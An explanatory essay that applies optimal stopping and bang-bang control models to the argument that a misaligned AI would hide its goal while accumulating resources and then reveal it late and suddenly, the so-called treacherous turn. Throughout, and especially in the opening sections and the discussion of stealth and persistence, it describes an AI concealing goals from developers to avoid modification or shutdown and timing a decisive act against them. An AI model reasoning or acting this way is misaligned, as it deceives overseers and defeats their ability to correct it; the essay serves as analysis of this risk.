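# Threshold rules in optimal stopping and control, and whether an AI's goals would show late and suddenly

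## The argument that an AI's goals would show late and suddenly

In many timing problems, the best policy is to do one thing until some quantity reaches a critical level, then switch to something else entirely. Mathematicians study these problems in the theories of optimal stopping and optimal control. One worry about artificial intelligence is that an AI with a goal of its own might follow the same pattern. It might spend a long time gathering resources or cooperating, as almost any AI in its position would, and act in a way that reveals its goal only near the end.

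An ordinary saver can look like this from the outside. Ronald Read, a retired petrol station attendant and janitor in Brattleboro, Vermont, bought shares for decades, reinvested the dividends and died in 2014 with nearly $8 million. He left $4.8 million to the local hospital and $1.2 million to the library. He "gave no hint of the size of his fortune", according to the Associated Press' *Man who lived modestly leaves millions in surprise donations* (2015), and the library's director recalled in TODAY.com's *Secret millionaire* that the news came "like a thunderbolt". A neighbour with access to Read's brokerage statements would have known about the money but not what it was for, since a reinvested dividend looks the same whether its owner plans to give the money away or spend it on himself. In hindsight there were faint clues, as he ate breakfast at the hospital's coffee shop and borrowed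 many library books. It isn't clear when Read decided on the bequests, so his case shows what onlookers could infer but not what he was planning while he saved.

### Thresholds and switches

A simpler case is a saver who has had one purchase in mind from the start. Her decision depends on her wealth, which is the *state variable*. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every value of the state variable, which here means every amount of wealth she might have. A *threshold rule* is a policy that gives one action below a critical value and another above it, such as "Reinvest everything until the account holds six million, then spend it all."

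*Optimal stopping* is the problem of choosing when to take a single, usually irreversible, action. Suppose someone selling a house gets one offer a day and pays for another day's advertising each time she refuses. She should compare each offer with the *continuation value*, the value of waiting now and acting optimally later. In simple versions of the problem, her best policy is to set a reserve price and take the first offer above it.

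In other problems the action is adjustable, like the pressure on a pedal, yet the best policy uses only the extremes of the range. To get from a standstill to a stop at some point down the road as quickly as possible, a driver should accelerate as hard as the car allows until a particular moment, and then brake as hard as it allows. Engineers call this *bang-bang control*. A saver's best plan has the same form if she could spend any fraction of her income each year but does best by spending none of it for decades and then all of it.

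### Why different goals look alike at first

A threshold rule explains why behaviour might change abruptly, but not why the goal behind it should stay hidden until then. For the goal to stay hidden, agents with very different goals have to act alike before the threshold, and the usual reason for expecting this is called *instrumental convergence*. In the standard statement of the idea, *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (the ends an agent values for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals as they are, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources.

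His deliberately odd examples include an AI that wants to calculate the decimals of pi, one that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and one that wants to make paperclips. Each has the same reason to begin by getting more energy and computing power. Even an AI with a modest goal may do this. If it wants exactly 32 paperclips, it can make them and then go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count, provided that it loses nothing by acquiring them and has no better use for them.

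An AI under supervision has a further reason to behave like every other AI. Its developers can modify it or shut it down, so showing a *misaligned* goal (one they did not intend) early would be self-defeating, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out. Training doesn't cleanly separate AIs with different goals either. In the "behavioral selection model" of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, an AI that wants reward and an AI with an almost arbitrary long-term goal can both behave in ways that reinforcement learning (training by reward) favours. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that AIs that behave almost identically in training can lead to radically different outcomes once in use. The AIs that behave alike in training include the one the developers were trying to build.

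Behaviour is *goal-specific* if an agent with a different final goal would not show it in the same situation. Paying for a hospital wing is goal-specific, but buying shares is not. Whether behaviour counts as goal-specific depends on which goals one compares. If an AI seized a data centre, an observer could tell that its goal was not the intended one, but not whether that goal concerned pi or paperclips.

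Computer scientists who study goal recognition measure how long a goal can stay hidden. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) uses "worst-case distinctiveness", the maximum number of steps an agent can take before it reveals its goal. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024), which traces the measure to Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), defines it for two goals as the length of the longest opening stretch of a plan that serves both. Suppose a visitor leaves a railway station for either the museum or the stadium, each ten streets away, and the best routes are the same for the first eight streets. The worst-case distinctiveness is 8, and someone following the visitor learns nothing about the destination for four-fifths of the walk.

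### The argument

Call the period in which an agent builds up resources or position, and spends little or nothing on its final goal, the *accumulation phase*. The *switch* is the change from that phase, or from compliance with an overseer, to goal-specific behaviour. The argument then goes like this:

1. Before the switch, the best behaviour is the same whatever the agent's final goal.
2. The best policy switches at a threshold, and switches completely.
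3. The agent crosses the threshold late.
4. The AI acts close to the best policy.

Therefore the AI's goal-specific behaviour appears late and suddenly.

This argument is a reconstruction that combines Bostrom's claim about instrumental goals with results from control theory that he does not use. The closest idea in writing about AI is the "treacherous turn", which LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* entry describes as an AI pretending to be aligned while weak and turning on humanity once strong. The steps are numbered because they can fail separately. If the best policy were to put gradually more resources into the goal, premise 2 would be false and the goal would show gradually. An AI that planned badly might reveal its goal early, whatever the best policy was.

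Premise 1 is also much stronger than instrumental convergence, though the two are easy to confuse. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes the convergence claim precise. He represents an agent's final goals by a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is for the agent, and he draws that function at random. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance or rule out any region of possible utility functions. A convergent instrumental goal is then one that most final goals make it rational to pursue. "Most" can mean 51 per cent, which is much weaker than "whatever the final goal".

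Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but he also proves that no convergent goal, power included, ranks every set of options an agent might face. An AI that wants paperclips and an AI that wants digits of pi would both prefer money to no money, but they may choose differently between a steelworks and a data centre, and may do so early. J. Dmitri Gallow, another philosopher, also tests the thesis with randomly selected desires and, on Tarsney's account, accepts some convergent goals but does not count power among them. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, but an AI early in its accumulation phase may see no such chance.

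Bostrom himself writes that one can predict that an agent will pursue the convergent instrumental values, but not the specific actions it will take to do so, and Premise 1 is about those actions.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) raises a different objection. Showing that something would help an agent reach its goals does not show that the agent will pursue it, because agents usually care about several things at once. Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, since he also values fairness and the welfare of others. He is mainly disputing the claim that AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is more than premise 1 needs. But his example also bears on premise 1. Two people saving money, one with scruples and one without, behave differently whenever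 they have the chance to commit a profitable crime, so what an agent refuses to do for money can depend on its particular goals long before it spends anything. Premise 1 is therefore most secure where the best way to gain resources is also one that an agent with scruples would accept.

Continued accumulation also gives evidence about the goal, because different goals have different thresholds. Someone saving for a car stops at perhaps $30,000, so a person who is still reinvesting at a million is not saving for a car. Premise 1 can hold strictly only among goals whose thresholds are still ahead, and each further year of accumulation leaves slightly fewer of them.

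Where the premise does hold, it is hard to judge an AI's goals by its record. Suppose that an overseer puts the chance that an AI is misaligned at 10 per cent. If a misaligned AI would give the same answer to a test question as the intended one, the answer is not evidence either way, and the chance is still 10 per cent after a thousand such answers. Thorstad reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sound moral reasons. That is decent evidence that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, which is mostly what Thorstad wants to show. But it is weak evidence about what a far more powerful system would do, because a misaligned system with the same understanding would have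 every reason to give the same answer.

### Late and sudden

A switch is *late* if it comes after most of the horizon has passed, or after most of the growth in capability. It is *sudden* if it takes a short time compared with the phase before it. People often use the two words together when they talk about AI, but either property can occur without the other.

A bidder in a week-long online auction who waits until ten seconds before the close and then bids her full price acts late and suddenly. A shopkeeper who works full time for thirty-five years and then hands the business to his daughter over the next ten changes late and gradually. On a six-hour drive, the change from town streets to motorway is early and sudden, because it comes after ten minutes and takes a few seconds. A young worker who spends a little of her first month's pay on sailing, and a little more every year, changes early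 and gradually, and her colleagues know about her boat by the first summer.

A switch can be sudden without being late. The driver who must reach a point and stop there in the least time always switches suddenly from accelerator to brake. If the brakes are exactly as strong as the engine, she switches halfway through the trip. If they are four times as strong, she switches after four-fifths of the time. The form of the problem makes the switch sudden, but its timing depends on the relative strength of the brakes and engine, so premises 2 and 3 need separate support.

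"Late" can mean late in time or late in capability growth, and the two can differ widely when growth is fast. If an agent's resources double every year for ten years, then after nine years 90 per cent of the time has passed but only about half of the growth has happened. A switch at that moment is late in time but about midway in capability. People who watch successive AI systems grow more capable may care more about capability than about time.

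### A change in behaviour without a change in goal

In this argument, the AI's goal and policy stay the same throughout, and its behavior changes because the situation moves the state variable past the threshold. The driver wants to arrive quickly both when she accelerates and when she brakes. Bostrom ends his essay with a case of this kind. An AI that cares only about the decimals of pi might promote human welfare for as long as that was the best way to get more decimals. Once it expected to get more by destroying humanity, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

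A much simpler system can show the same pattern without planning. Thorstad describes an experiment by Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022), who trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned the goal of collecting keys as well as the goal of opening chests, and when the researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. The key-collecting goal had not shown earlier because the two goals had never required different behavior in training, not because the agent was waiting for an opportunity.

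Goals can also change. Bostrom thinks an agent has a standing reason to resist this, since it will achieve less of what it now wants if it later wants something else, though he allows exceptions, such as an agent that alters its goals so that others will trust it with a deal. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* raises the possibility that reflection and deliberation will reshape an AI's motivations, an effect the model leaves out. An AI that had newly acquired a goal and one that had held it all along might look identical from outside on the day their behaviour changed. A perfect reading of their motives a year earlier would have told them apart, because it would have found the goal only in the second AI, whose behaviour did not yet reveal it.

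## Optimal stopping and why waiting ends at a threshold

An agent whose goal never changes can do best by keeping quiet for years and then acting without warning. Optimal stopping theory gives the conditions under which this is the best policy. Some of its simplest models concern someone who holds an advantage and risks losing it by using it. For example, a government that has turned an enemy spy into a double agent can have him pass on a convincing lie, but the lie may expose him. The lie gains little in a quiet year, but if the government saves him for an invasion, the enemy may find him out first.

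Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, saw the same problem in cracked codes and new weapons, and illustrated the trade-off with a dice game. His figures fit a game in which the player loses the number rolled, in dollars, whenever he passes and wins double the number when he acts. Acting on any roll earns $7 on average. Waiting for a three or more earns $8.25, the best possible average. Waiting for a six is worse than not waiting at all. It loses $3 on average, because the player passes five times on average before the six comes and pays each time.

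### A one-time advantage

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned the game into a general model. Their case is someone who knows of a flaw in a rival's computer system, but the mathematics would be the same for the double agent. Each year's *stakes*, s, are how much the holder of such an advantage would gain by using it that year. She knows this year's stakes, but for later years she knows only how likely each level is, and nothing she does affects them. She acts if the stakes are at least a threshold, T, and otherwise waits. G(T) is her average gain in the years when she acts. If the stakes follow the roll of a fair die and she acts only on a five or a six, G(T) is 5.5.

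The model needs three more quantities:

- *Persistence*, P, is the chance that the advantage will still work next year if she doesn't use it now.
- *Stealth*, S, is the chance that it will still work next year if she does.
- The discount factor, w, is what a dollar next year is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev take 0.9 as typical (and call it a discount rate).

Let V be the value of holding the advantage at the start of a year, before the holder sees the stakes. With probability Pr(s ≥ T) the stakes are high enough and she acts. She then gains G(T) on average, and with probability S she still has an advantage worth V next year, so acting is worth G(T) + wSV. Otherwise she waits, which is worth wPV. Weighting the two by their chances gives

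V = Pr(s ≥ T) × [G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)] × wPV.

V appears on both sides because next year, if the advantage survives, she faces the same problem again. Collecting the terms in V gives

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T) × w(P − S)].

The fraction divides what she expects to gain in a year by the share of the advantage's value lost in a year. Discounting and discovery remove 1 − wP of that value even if she never acts, and acting removes a further w(P − S).

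Suppose that P is 0.8 and that using the advantage halves its chance of surviving, so that S is 0.4. Then 1 − wP is 0.28 and w(P − S) is 0.36. If she acts on a three or more, she acts with probability 2/3 and gains 4.5 on average, so the top is 3. The bottom is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52, and V is 5.77. The same sum for each threshold gives one column of a table in Axelrod and Iliev's article:

| She acts on | Chance of acting in a year | Average gain, G(T) | Value, V |
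|---|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 1/6 | 6 | 2.94 |
| 5 or more | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.58 |
| 4 or more | 1/2 | 5 | 5.43 |
| 3 or more | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.77 |
| 2 or more | 5/6 | 4 | 5.75 |
| any roll | 1 | 3.5 | 5.47 |

The best threshold is three. Waiting for a six is by far the worst policy, partly because half the time the holder would lose the advantage before using it.

The table compares only threshold rules, but no other kind of rule does better here. Acting is worth s + wSV and waiting is worth wPV, so she should act when s is at least w(P − S)V, which is 0.36 × 5.77, or about 2.08. That means waiting on a two and acting on a three or higher. Acting is worth more when this year's stakes are higher, but the worth of waiting stays the same because next year's stakes depend on a fresh roll of the die. So if acting is better at one level of stakes, it is also better at every higher level.

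None of this makes the holder act late. With a threshold of three, she acts in two years out of three, and usually for the first time in the first or second year. Her change of behaviour is also not permanent if the advantage survives. She may act on a five, then wait again when the next roll is a one. Acting is final only when S is zero, and this is a stopping problem in the strict sense only in that case.

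### What makes the holder patient

In the same example, with stealth always half of persistence, the best policy at a persistence of 0.4 or less is to act on any roll, because an unused advantage is too likely to be gone next year to be worth saving. The best threshold rises to three at a persistence of 0.8 and to four when an unused advantage is certain to last.

Stealth makes the advantage more valuable, as persistence does, but it lowers the best threshold instead of raising it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is three when stealth is 0.1, two when it is 0.5 and one when it is 0.7. If using the advantage doesn't make its loss any more likely, its owner has no reason to pass up even the smallest gain.

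Persistence can be very high. Axelrod and Iliev cite evidence that only 3 to 5 per cent of the flaws found in two web browsers over three years were independently rediscovered. An attacker who had found one of those flaws could have waited with little risk of losing it. But both quantities also depend on the target, because a vigilant target finds more unexploited flaws and notices exploitation sooner.

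The best threshold also depends on how widely the stakes vary. Suppose the faces of the die set the stakes at 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 instead of 1 to 6, so that stakes are low in most years and very high in a few. Consider an advantage that works only once but lasts for ever if unused. With the ordinary die, its owner should act on a five or a six, which comes in the third year on average. With the doubling die, she should wait for the 32, which comes in the sixth year on average. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that low stealth, high persistence, and large stakes in rare events all favour patience.

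If the stakes never vary, there is no reason to wait. Waiting a year only delays the same gain and risks losing the advantage, so the best policy is to use it "as soon and as long as possible". Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who exploit stolen credit card details, for whom the stakes are much the same from year to year.

In his earlier article, Axelrod suggested using this in writing treaties. If the parties divide a troop withdrawal into stages with roughly equal stakes, no stage is an especially good moment to break the agreement by surprise. Breaking a treaty also forfeits whatever the treaty would still have brought, so acting at once isn't always worthwhile. If cheating isn't worth that loss at the first stage, and the stages are alike, it won't be worth it at the fifth. Constant stakes therefore lead an agent to act at the first opportunity or never, because no later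 opportunity is better.

The model therefore supports a late switch only under particular conditions. An AI planning one decisive act against its developers would probably have low stealth, because they would notice the act. Its persistence is less clear, since they might retrain or replace it before it acted. Where the conditions hold, observers learn little from years without incident. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low or moderate, since an attacker may be saving its capabilities for higher stakes.

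Two of the model's assumptions fit an ambitious AI badly. The first is that the holder can't influence the stakes, whereas an agent that gathers resources raises what it could gain by acting later. The second is that she cares only about the average result, which, as Axelrod points out, ignores dislike of risk and the possibility of running out of money while waiting for a good roll.

### Waiting to invest

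A model in which the stakes jump from year to year suits wars and crises, but many opportunities change more smoothly. The standard economic model of investment for these cases starts with a firm that can delay building a factory but can't get its money back once it has built.

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) begins with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chances, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the factory's expected income is worth $1,100 today, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. If the firm instead waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, it loses nothing when the price falls and gets a factory worth far more than it cost when the price rises. This plan is worth $386 today, so the firm should wait,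 even though building now would be profitable and waiting costs it a year's income.

The $386 is the continuation value, which the firm gives up if it builds now. The full cost of building is therefore $800 plus $386, or $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 the firm would get. If the factory cost less than $642, the income lost by waiting a year would outweigh the benefit of learning the price first, and the firm should build at once.

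*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) solved the problem for a project whose value changes continuously and an opportunity to invest that never expires. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck later made the model central to their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). The state variable, x, is the value of the finished project. It follows geometric Brownian motion, which means that its percentage changes are random, with a constant average and spread, and past changes don't help predict future ones. The investor can pay a fixed cost, I, at any time to receive the project.

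The interest rate, r, is what the investor earns on her money while she waits. The payout rate, δ, is the finished project's yearly income as a share of its worth. She forgoes this income while she waits. The volatility, σ, is the typical size of the random percentage change in x over a year. If investors don't mind risk, the project's worth must grow by r − δ a year on average, so that growth and income together match the interest rate.

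Let F(x) be the value of having the opportunity when the project is worth x. While the investor waits, the opportunity pays her nothing, so its value has to grow by r a year on average to be worth holding. In symbols,

½σ²x²F″(x) + (r − δ)xF′(x) = rF(x).

The second term on the left is the growth in F that comes from the average growth of x, and the first is the growth that comes from x's random movements. The graph of F curves upwards, so a rise in x adds more to F than an equal fall takes away. Uncertainty therefore adds to the opportunity's value even when x isn't expected to grow.

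The solution has the form F(x) = ax^β, where a and β are constants. Putting this into the equation gives a condition on the exponent:

½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β = r.

Pindyck uses an interest rate and a payout rate of 4 per cent each and, in one case, a volatility of 20 per cent. The middle term is then zero and the condition becomes 0.02β(β − 1) = 0.04, or β(β − 1) = 2. The exponent β is therefore 2. (The equation has another root, −1, but it would make the opportunity enormously valuable when the project was nearly worthless.)

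Two more conditions determine the threshold, x*. The first is *value matching*, which requires the opportunity at the threshold to be worth exactly what the investor gets by using it.

F(x*) = x* − I

The second is *smooth pasting*, which means that the opportunity's value and the profit from acting have the same slope at the threshold. That profit is x − I, so it rises by one dollar for every dollar that x rises.

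F′(x*) = 1

Together they give x* = βI/(β − 1). When β = 2, the threshold is 2I, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If she followed a simple cost-benefit comparison and built as soon as the project was worth slightly more than it cost, she would build far too early.

### Why the slopes must match

Value matching follows almost directly from the definitions, but smooth pasting needs an argument. Suppose building costs $1 million and the investor plans to build when x reaches 1.5. Just below 1.5, the value of her opportunity rises by only about 67 cents for each dollar that x rises. Above 1.5, her profit from building rises by a full dollar. If she waits a moment longer when x is at 1.5, she therefore gains more from a small rise than she loses from an equal fall. Waiting is better than building at that point, so 1.5 can't be the best threshold.

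Now suppose that she plans to build at 3. When x is 2.5, the plan is worth about $1.39 million, but she could build at once for a profit of $1.5 million, so her threshold is too high. The two graphs meet without a kink or a crossing only when the threshold is 2. F(x) is then x²/4, and the gap between the value of waiting and the profit from acting shrinks smoothly to zero as x approaches 2, although the investor's behaviour stays the same until she builds.

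In the working-paper version of their article, McDonald and Siegel (1982) reach the result by a different route that makes the trade-off easier to see. They let the investor pick any threshold C and work out what the plan is worth today. If the project is worth x₀ now, the plan is worth

(C − I) × (x₀/C)^β.

The first factor is her profit when she builds. The second reduces that profit because she has to wait for it and may never get it. Suppose the project is now worth exactly its cost of $1 million, so building today would gain nothing. If she waits until it is worth $2 million, the profit is $1 million and the second factor is 1/4, so the opportunity is worth $250,000. If she waits for $1.5 million, the profit is $500,000 and the second factor is 4/9. If she waits for $3 million, the profit is $2 million but the second factor is only 1/9. Both of these plans are worth about $222,000.

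They also offer a rule of thumb. If the project's worth isn't expected to grow, and the variance of its yearly changes (the square of the volatility) equals the interest rate, the investor should wait until the worth is double the cost. Pindyck's numbers meet both conditions, since 20 per cent squared is 4 per cent.

### How the threshold moves

With other numbers, the threshold can be much closer to the cost or much further from it. If the volatility in Pindyck's example is 30 per cent instead of 20, the investor should wait until the project is worth about 2.8 times its cost. Greater uncertainty makes the opportunity more valuable, but it also makes the owner wait longer to use it. Pindyck thinks this helps explain the behaviour of oil companies in the mid-1980s, when oil prices had fallen but had also become harder to predict. The companies paid more than ever for land with oil under it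 while spending less on developing it. An agent in an accumulation phase does roughly the same thing when it acquires opportunities and leaves them unused.

A higher payout rate has the opposite effect, because the investor forgoes more income by waiting. Raising the rate from 4 to 8 per cent lowers the threshold from 2 times the cost to about 1.4. At a payout rate of zero there is no threshold, and the investor never builds, however valuable the project becomes, because she forgoes nothing by waiting.

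The opportunity may also disappear. For example, a rival may bring out a better version of an invention before its inventor launches it. The chance of such a loss per unit of time is called the *hazard of waiting*. McDonald and Siegel show that the investor should add this hazard to her discount rate. In the running example, a hazard of 8 per cent a year lowers the threshold from 2 times the cost to 1.5 times, and a hazard of 20 per cent a year lowers it to 1.33 times. Low persistence likewise lowers the threshold in the dice model.

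A fixed deadline makes the threshold change over time. On the last day the investor gains nothing by waiting, so she should build if the project is worth more than its cost. Earlier she should demand more, because she still has time to see how its value changes. One can find each day's threshold by working backwards from the last day, comparing the profit from building that day with the value of waiting until the next. She might pass up a good project in January and accept a worse one in December, even though her aims have not changed.

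The threshold alone does not determine how long the investor waits. In Pindyck's example, a project now worth exactly its cost has only a 50 per cent chance of ever reaching the threshold of twice its cost. So half of the investors who follow the best policy from that point never build, and even a lifetime of observation would not distinguish them from people with no interest in the project. If the project starts at 1.95 times its cost, the investor will often build within a few months.

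### When the best rule is a threshold

The best policy is a threshold rule if the value of acting now minus the value of waiting changes sign only once, from negative to positive, as the state variable rises. It is then best to wait below the point where the sign changes and act above it. In the dice model, the difference is s − w(P − S)V, which rises steadily with s and so can cross zero only once.

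McDonald and Siegel assume that their investment model has a single threshold, and they acknowledge they haven't proved it. Waiting could conceivably become the better choice again at some much higher project value. They think this unlikely, because waiting is valuable mainly as protection in case the project turns out badly, and that protection matters less the further the project's worth rises above its cost.

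An investor who delays briefly saves interest on the cost, at a rate of rI, and loses income from the project, at a rate of δx. In the example with a cost of $1 million, she saves $40,000 a year whatever the project is worth. She loses $80,000 a year when it is worth $2 million and $120,000 when it is worth $3 million. Because only the loss grows with the project's value, waiting never becomes attractive again above the $2 million threshold. Between $1 million and $2 million she also loses more than she saves, but waiting is still worthwhile because the project may fall in value, and she can then decide not to build it.

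The condition fails in some simple and realistic cases. Axelrod reports a proof that a threshold rule is best in his model, but adds that it need not be best in a broader class of models based on Markov processes, where the chances of what happens next depend on the present state. In those models, this year's stakes could help predict next year's, which is impossible when a fair die determines the stakes.

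A small example shows how this can make the rule fail. Suppose a government has a double agent whom it can use only once and who is in no danger of discovery until then. It values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's. If the stakes are 5, a quarrel with a neighbour is dying down, and the stakes will be 1 from next year on. If they are 6, a crisis is building, and next year they will be either 20 or 1, with equal chances. At 5 the government should use the agent, because waiting is worth only 0.9. At 6 it should wait, because waiting is worth 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 1), or 9.45. At 20 it should act. So the best policy is to act at 5, wait at 6 and act at 20, which no single threshold can describe.

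If an AI's opportunities today help to predict its opportunities tomorrow, as they would if its capabilities were growing steadily, this case may be closer to its situation than the fair die is. Observers who saw the government hold back at 6 might wrongly conclude that it would also hold back at 5. That would follow if the government were using a threshold rule, but here it isn't.

### A choice between two projects

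Even when the state variable moves as it does in McDonald and Siegel's model, a second option can be enough to make the threshold rule fail. *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2003) studies an investor who can build either a small plant or a large one, such as a gas plant or a nuclear plant, but not both. Avinash Dixit had argued in 1993 that the investor should find each plant's threshold separately, wait for the threshold of the plant with the more valuable opportunity, and at any higher price build whichever plant was then more profitable. Décamps and colleagues show that this last step is wrong whenever the small plant is the more valuable opportunity.

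Suppose that the gas plant costs $1 billion and that the nuclear plant costs $5 billion and produces twice as much electricity. Let x be the worth of the gas plant in billions, which goes up and down with the price of electricity. The profit from building is x − 1 for the gas plant and 2x − 5 for the nuclear plant. Keep the earlier rates, so that the exponent is again 2. On its own, the gas plant would be worth building once x reached 2, and the nuclear plant once x reached 5. Solving Décamps and colleagues' equations with these numbers gives the following policy:

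- Below 2, wait.
- From 2 to about 2.83, build the gas plant.
- From about 2.83 to about 5.22, wait.
- Above about 5.22, build the nuclear plant.

The second waiting region is easiest to understand when x is 4, where either plant would bring a profit of $3 billion. Suppose that a short time later x is either 4.1 or 3.9, with equal chances. At 4.1 the investor builds the nuclear plant for a profit of $3.2 billion, and at 3.9 she builds the gas plant for $2.9 billion. The average is $3.05 billion, which is better than building either plant now. The delay costs her some income, but if it is short enough, she gains more than she loses. The lost income is proportional to the length of the delay, while the typical movement in x, and so the gain from waiting, is proportional to the square root of that length, which shrinks more slowly. With the best policy, the opportunity at 4 is worth about $3.3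 billion.

An investor who starts at 3.5 and sees the price of electricity fall will build the gas plant when x reaches 2.83, because the better option then looks too far off to wait for. An observer who expected her to act only when her prospects improved would miss this. Between 5 and 5.22 she waits, although she would build at once if either plant were the only one available.

The second waiting region disappears if the volatility in this example is above about 25 per cent. The gas plant is then never worth building, and the best policy is again a single threshold, the one for the nuclear plant. In the first draft of their paper, Décamps and colleagues let the investor build the gas plant and upgrade to the nuclear one later, and the second waiting region can then exist even at very high volatility. They add that with more than two projects there can be several such regions.

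An investor who starts when x is low builds the gas plant once x reaches 2, so she never encounters the second waiting region. To someone watching, she is following an ordinary threshold rule. The region matters only to an investor who is already in it when the opportunity first appears. For an AI, that might mean a new model that was much more capable than the last one from its first day in use, and so had never passed through the lower levels.

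### One indivisible act

Premise 2 of the argument about AI contains two claims, that the best policy switches at a threshold and that it switches completely. The failures described above count against only the first claim. The government with the double agent and the investor with two plants do nothing for a while and then do everything at once, even though no single threshold describes when they act.

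The switch is complete in all these models partly because they allow only waiting or acting in full. Décamps and colleagues say the standard case involves a "single indivisible project". The investor can build the factory or not, but she can't build a tenth of it, see how it does and then decide about the rest. With such a choice, any change from waiting to acting is sudden, whatever the agent wants and however gradually its prospects have improved. Optimal stopping therefore supports premise 2 where an AI has one decisive act available that it can't divide or take back. An AI that could begin with a small part of the act might start much earlier and show its goal gradually.

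## Bang-bang control and the agent that reinvests everything

An agent that can divide its income in any proportion may still do best by spending none of it on its goal for decades and then spending all of it. The standard example is a factory whose owner can sell its output or use it to expand. In *Notes on Optimal Control Theory*, Calogero (2020) asks what fraction of the output the owner should reinvest at each moment to maximize total sales by a fixed final date.

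An agent saving for a goal faces the same problem. Its capital, k, is the state variable, and each unit of capital produces α units of output a year. The agent reinvests a fraction u of the output and spends the rest on its goal, so its capital grows at the rate uαk and it spends at the rate (1 − u)αk. The payoff is its total spending by the final date, T. The agent can't spend its capital, and any capital left at the end is worth nothing.

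Suppose that the agent starts with one unit of capital, that α is 0.1 and that T is 100 years. If it reinvests everything, its capital doubles about every seven years. Here is what some possible policies achieve:

| Policy | Total spent on the goal |
|---|---|
| Spend all output from the start | 10 |
| Reinvest half of output throughout | 147 |
| Reinvest nine-tenths of output throughout | 900 |
| Reinvest everything until year 50, then spend all output | 742 |
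| The same, switching in year 80 | 5,962 |
| The same, switching in year 90 | 8,103 |
| The same, switching in year 95 | 6,680 |
| The same, switching in year 99 | 1,993 |

If the agent waits one more year before switching, its capital will be about 10 per cent larger, but it will have one less year of spending. With 20 years left, a year is only 5 per cent of the remaining time, so it should wait. With five years left, a year is 20 per cent, so it should already have switched. The gain and the loss balance when 10 years remain, or 1/α in general, so the best date to switch is T − 1/α. By then the agent's capital has grown about 8,100-fold. It spends nothing for the first 90 years, then 810 units a year for the last 10.

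### Why half measures lose

The table compares only a few of the endlessly many ways the agent could vary the fraction. The *maximum principle*, which the Soviet mathematician Lev Pontryagin and his students formulated in 1956, deals with all of them together. It replaces the search for a best plan over the whole century with a separate, much easier choice at each moment.

The *shadow price* of capital, p, links the moments. It is how much one more unit of capital at a given moment would add to the final total if the agent acted optimally from then on. In year 95, an extra unit would produce 0.1 a year for five years, and the agent would spend all of that output, so p is 0.5. In year 70, an extra unit would grow to 7.4 units by year 90, and each of those would then fund one unit of spending over the last ten years, so p is 7.4. Over the whole period, p falls from about 8,100 at the start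 to zero at the final date.

The agent can now put a value on both uses of its output. The sum of the two is the *Hamiltonian*:

H = (1 − u)αk + p × uαk.

The first term is what the agent spends on its goal now, and the second is the value of the capital it adds. Border (2010), in *Introduction to Capital Theory*, reads the same formula as a firm's dividends plus its retained earnings, with the earnings valued at what they are really worth to the firm. The maximum principle requires the best policy to make H as large as possible at every moment. Rearranging gives

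H = αk × [1 + (p − 1)u].

Each unit of the day's output, from the first to the last, is worth 1 if the agent spends it and p if the agent reinvests it. For given values of k and p, the graph of H against u is therefore a straight line, and its highest point is at one end. The agent should reinvest everything if p is above 1 and nothing if p is below 1. In either case, reinvesting half would give a value of H halfway between the two extremes, which is worse than the better one.

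In the last phase, p = α(T − t), because a unit of capital produces α a year for the remaining T − t years. This value falls to 1 at t = T − 1/α, the date the simpler reasoning gave.

When p is exactly 1, the agent has no reason to prefer either use of its output. If p stayed at 1 for several years, the agent could split its output any way it liked during those years, and the switch would not have to be sudden. Calogero shows that p can't stay there. As time passes, a unit of capital loses the value of what it has just produced, because it can't produce that again. When p is 1, it is therefore falling by 0.1 a year.

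The shadow price does stay at its critical value in another of his examples. Engineers are building a mountain road with a limit on its slope, and the cost depends on how far the road lies above or below the ground. The action is the choice of slope, and the Hamiltonian is again linear in it. But where the ground is gentle enough, the best road follows the ground, whatever its slope. So a linear Hamiltonian leads to a bang-bang policy only if the shadow price doesn't stay at its critical value.

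Any best policy must meet the conditions of the maximum principle, but a policy can meet them without being best. Calogero therefore checks the factory owner's plan against a further condition, due to the economist Kenneth Arrow, and the plan meets it.

Border points out that a manager who knows the shadow price doesn't need to be far-sighted. She can choose the right investment each day by comparing two numbers. But someone has to work out the shadow price, which depends on everything that will happen up to the final date.

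### Late, but only just sudden

In this model the switch is both late and sudden, but the agent would lose different amounts by departing from each property. It would lose 98 per cent of the best possible total if it reinvested half its output throughout, and 91 per cent if it switched completely but in year 50.

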